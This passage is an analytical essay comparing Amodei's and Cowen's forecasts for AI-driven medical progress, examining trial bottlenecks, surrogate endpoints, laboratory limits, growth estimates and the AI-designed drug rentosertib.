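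The post's author agrees and adds that cheap drug candidates make rival regulators more important. The main example is China, which has a market large enough to support new drugs by itself, and now has faster approvals and better trials than before. The author writes that more new drugs now come from China than from Europe. This is some evidence against Cowen's doubts about adding talent, but China also improved its institutions, so it does not show what talent could have done alone. A rival regulator could put pressure on the FDA or let patients elsewhere benefit first, but it would still need trials that doctors trusted.

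The author expects the earliest benefit to come from old drugs. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, American doctors may prescribe it for others without waiting for another approval, and AI could search thousands of approved drugs for new uses. When the RECOVERY trial found that the steroid dexamethasone helped some COVID-19 patients, doctors began prescribing it within hours. Reusing old drugs avoids the approval delay Cowen describes, but the new uses still have to be tested, as dexamethasone was in RECOVERY, a large randomized trial. Nor can it supply the new kinds of treatment that much of Amodei's forecast depends on.

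Pressure for reform may also fail. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a January 2025 response to Amodei, finds his scientific forecast plausible but questions his hope that AI will help improve the clinical trial system. People have had creative ideas for reforming American healthcare for decades, but political will was lacking. The essay supports Cowen's view that institutions will be slow to change, though it was not a reply to him.

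### How well biologists understand the machine

*AI and the FDA* also argues for relying less on randomized trials, which measure a drug's average effect across many patients. A mechanic who has diagnosed a fault fixes it without running a trial, and the author thinks medicine should become more like car repair as knowledge of the body grows. Treatments tailored to one patient's molecular condition would make the average even less relevant.

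Mechanics can do this because they know how an engine works. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a November 2024 response to Amodei, gives several reasons to think that biologists are far from understanding living things this well. They often have to put a plant gene into the bacterium *E. coli* to find out whether it will produce a working protein there. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. A drug designer who cannot predict results like these still needs to test drugs on groups of patients.

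McCarty finds Amodei's vision inspiring, but argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical and that laboratories must remove them before AI can reach its full potential there. The essay deliberately leaves out clinical trials and concentrates on the work that comes before them:

- **Cloning.** Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Faster-growing bacteria, or methods that need no living cells, could save a day or two.
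- **Making DNA.** The price fell from about $20 per base (one letter of the code) in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen further since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 bases, or about $300 of DNA for each design.
- **Measurement.** Most methods give a snapshot of a cell, while a model that predicts its behaviour needs data on how it changes over time.

Replacing *E. coli* with the faster-growing marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* would save useful time, but only a few hours out of a week's work. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and *V. natriegens* every 9.4, while human cells divide about once a day. Growing a billion cells from one takes 30 divisions, or 10 hours with *E. coli* and under 5 with *V. natriegens*.

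Automation would help too, but McCarty doubts that it will come quickly, because common experiments often fail to replicate. He quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, who spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one of his laboratory's projects. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film in the dish.

If McCarty is right, Cowen was optimistic about AI when he assumed in his drug example that good ideas would come ten times as fast. If slow laboratory work limited discovery to twice its current speed, the 12-year process would take 9.5 years instead of 7.5, assuming no reform of trials.

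## The 2026 argument over clinical trials

Faster laboratory work would not shorten the years a drug spends in human testing. Early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if it expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Patel imagined the geniuses starting their own drug company, and said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that he had made the same point in his essay, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast".

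Critics soon said Amodei had predicted that clinical trials would take one year. In the published transcript, the figure comes from Patel, who says "suppose it takes a year for the clinical trials", and Amodei neither accepts nor rejects it. But Amodei's 2024 essay had already assumed about a year per drug, so the criticism still applies to his view.

### What Amodei conceded

Amodei sounded closer to Cowen in this interview than in his essay. He called the arrival of powerful AI "the starting gun", after which companies must still discover each drug, manufacture it and get it approved by the regulator. He said the COVID-19 vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio persists in remote places after 50 years of vaccination. He allowed that trillions of dollars in revenue might not come until five years after powerful AI, though he doubted it would take that long. Anthropic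 buys computing power with such delays in mind, because a company that expected the revenue a year too early could go bankrupt.

Amodei also worried that AI would find drugs faster than the approval process could handle them, and that the pipeline would "get jammed up". Cowen had written almost exactly this about the FDA a year earlier. Amodei proposed lighter regulation, arguing that regulators built the present system for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects. He thought markets in rich countries would usually get a clearly superior drug past the obstacles, and was more concerned about poor countries. In a New York Times interview that February, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, he said the speed of progress is limited because people must either comply with the laws on new medicines or change them.

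Some listeners thought Amodei had conceded too much. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that slow adoption is a huge barrier but argues that his modest predictions about AI's impact don't fit his bold ones about its abilities.

### If half of all drugs worked

Patel's remark about failure suggests a way to get more medicines without shortening any trial. The writer Ruxandra Teslo says about 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed, while the FDA's figures for each phase imply 6 or 7%. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield five times as many medicines as at Teslo's rate.

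Approvals would then rise from about 50 a year to 250. Ten years at that rate would bring 2,500 drugs, which would take 50 years at the current rate. Fifty years is the low end of Amodei's range.

However, a successful drug uses more trial capacity than a failed one. Most failures drop out before Phase 3, where trials are largest. At the FDA's rates, 100 drugs entering Phase 1 lead to about 23 Phase 3 trials, but 50 successful drugs would need at least 50. If hospitals could still run only 23, approvals could rise to at most 23, about three and a half times the current six or seven. Teslo puts the average success rate in Phase 3 much higher, at about 58%. At that rate, even perfect candidates would yield only 1.7 times as many approvals from a fixed number of Phase 3 trials.

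Larger effects would help, because a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients. The full fivefold gain therefore depends on AI finding drugs that work much better, as well as more drugs that work.

### Teslo's critique

Ruxandra Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster and cheaper trials. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), she argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better molecule doesn't make it easier to recruit patients, ship temperature-sensitive vials or satisfy unclear rules. Marginal Revolution excerpted the essay in February 2026 without comment, so we can't tell from the excerpt how far Cowen agrees.

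She also doubts that AI can reach very high success rates without faster trials. Most AI systems for drug development learn from cells in dishes and from animals, which often respond differently from people. To predict whether a new drug will succeed, AI needs many more results from small early trials, which show how a drug behaves in the human body. Each round of learning therefore has to wait for a trial. Some of the data already exists but is scattered among the companies that ran the trials. Persuading them to share it could improve predictions before any new trial finished.

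Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict human responses unusually well. About 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet only two drugs for the disease are in late-stage development, because a Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

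The example shows how little a high success rate reduces costs. If a Phase 3 trial costs $1 billion and 58% succeed, companies spend about $1.7 billion on such trials for each success. At 84%, they spend about $1.2 billion. The saving is useful, but companies still risk an enormous sum on each drug. Osteoporosis patients can already take cheap generic drugs, which reduces the reward for inventing a new one. The cost of trials is therefore probably not the only reason for the lack of investment.

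### Fewer patients or less time

A powerful drug could also shorten an osteoporosis trial, depending on how quickly it works. When an outcome either happens or doesn't, the variation s² in the rule of thumb for trial size becomes p(1 − p), where p is the average risk across the two groups, and d becomes the difference between their risks.

Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, and the drug starts to protect people immediately. The rule gives these approximate numbers of patients per group:

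| Drug's effect | One year of follow-up | Three years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents half of fractures | 2,400 | 760 |
| Prevents 90% of fractures | 540 | 175 |

A one-year trial of the stronger drug needs fewer people than a three-year trial of the weaker one, so in this case Amodei is right that a better drug can make a trial shorter as well as smaller. Real osteoporosis trials are much larger than these, partly because they compare a new drug with existing treatments, which already prevent some fractures.

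Enrolling more people does not shorten a trial if the benefit takes years to develop. A drug that slows ageing in healthy 50-year-olds might hardly change their death rate in the first year, even if it later adds decades to their lives, so a one-year trial could miss the benefit even with a million participants. Drugs to prevent Alzheimer's disease have the same problem if people must start taking them long before symptoms appear. A short trial would also miss side effects that develop late. Teslo expects investors to favour diseases with quick endpoints, such as many cancers, while research on ageing falls behind.

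### What could shorten the wait

A reliable surrogate endpoint can remove much of the waiting. For osteoporosis, bone density is the obvious candidate, because doctors can measure it long before enough patients break bones. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get it accepted as an endpoint. She says scattered data, a slow and opaque regulatory process, and weak funding held it back. Funding was weak, she argues, because any company can use a surrogate once someone else has paid to validate it. AI could help find such markers and analyse the evidence for them, but it would not remove those obstacles by itself.

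Surrogates also influence which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of blood cancer approvals and about half of those for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23%.

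But a surrogate can mislead. Riggs and colleagues (1990), in *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis*, found that fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% over four years without significantly reducing spinal fractures, and the women who took it broke more bones elsewhere. Regulators have good reason to demand evidence that a marker predicts real benefit, but collecting it requires the kind of long trial the marker is meant to replace.

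Teslo also recommends Australia's system for early trials. An ethics committee reviews the plan and the regulator only receives a notification, though it can still inspect or stop the trial. In informal interviews, industry leaders told her that patients get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States. The FDA's initial review takes only 30 days, so most of the time saved must come from simpler preparation. The reform would produce human data sooner, but it would not shorten the years that patients spend in Phase 3.

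### Cowen's 40 years

Cowen gave his 40-year forecast for medicine in Sana's *Strange Loop* interview, *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, recorded shortly before GPT-5.6 came out. He thinks people will still die of old age, so his forecast does not include the doubled lifespan on Amodei's list.

Cowen's timetable is long because he doubts that simulations can replace experiments in most sciences within the next 20 or 30 years. He expects millions of people to run those experiments, most of them without doctorates. Robots could do some of that work if they improve as quickly as Amodei hopes, but they could not replace patients in trials.

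Cowen didn't say how much faster than normal this would be. If the same cures would take a century without AI, 40 years would be a 2.5-fold compression, compared with the tenfold or more that Amodei considers possible. This is a rough estimate that depends on the assumed century. If the cures would otherwise take 200 years, Cowen's forecast would be a fivefold compression, or 50 years of progress in ten.

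He also explained why such progress might hardly show in GDP. No amount of money can buy a cure for pancreatic cancer before it is invented, so its price is in effect infinite. Statisticians measure growth by comparing quantities and prices over time, and they have no sensible way to record a price falling from infinity to, say, $100,000. If 60,000 Americans a year bought the cure at that price, they would spend $6 billion, or 0.02% of a $30 trillion economy. Cowen thought healthcare might grow to 30 or 40% of GDP. He considers it the sector with the worst bottlenecks, so he expects measured growth to stay low while people's lives change enormously.

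Forecasts made in 2026 differed even more on economic growth than on medicine. Amodei told Patel that growth might reach 10 to 20% a year, and *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), quotes 10 to 15% from his New York Times interview. They consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. An economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing 15% a year becomes eight times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's own institute, describes three scenarios, in which AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030, raises GDP by 8%, or pushes growth to 15% a year. Cowen's half-point guess is close to the lowest of the three. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is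 lower still, at 0.5% of extra growth in total over a decade, according to Princeton (2026).

### Rentosertib

The best-documented test of how AI changes a drug's timetable is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Healthy volunteers began taking the drug in early 2022.

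Xu and colleagues (2025) published the Phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine* as *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in the drug groups had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

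These results are encouraging, but the two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the 95% confidence intervals for their average changes overlap. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that the first Phase 3 patient received the drug on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years, in 2029 or 2030, if all goes well. Human testing and review would then have taken about eight years, compared with 18 months to find the molecule.

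This is the pattern Cowen predicted, with fast discovery followed by trials of roughly the usual length. But the AI that designed rentosertib was far weaker than the AI in Amodei's forecast, and the drug has not yet shown an effect like that of the COVID-19 vaccines, so its timeline is weak evidence of how quickly a much better drug could complete trials. Biology also didn't cause all of the delay. Fifteen months passed between publication of the 12-week trial and the first Phase 3 dose, and better planning, more money or simpler rules might shorten gaps like that.

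Mathematics had no such delay in 2026, because proofs don't have to be tested on patients. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Cowen had told Sana that AI would probably solve many of the most famous open problems, and that progress would be "pretty uncapped" in sciences that don't need experiments.

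### Whether the clock has started

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. He told Patel early in 2026 that it did not yet exist, and that if it did, "everyone in Washington would know it." He was 90% confident that it would arrive within ten years, and he had a hunch, at roughly 50%, that it would take one to three.

By December 2026, AI had met Amodei's standard for powerful AI in mathematics, but his definition covers most fields. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. By Amodei's definition, his compressed century had probably not begun. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2038, while Cowen's 40 years would run until about 2066.
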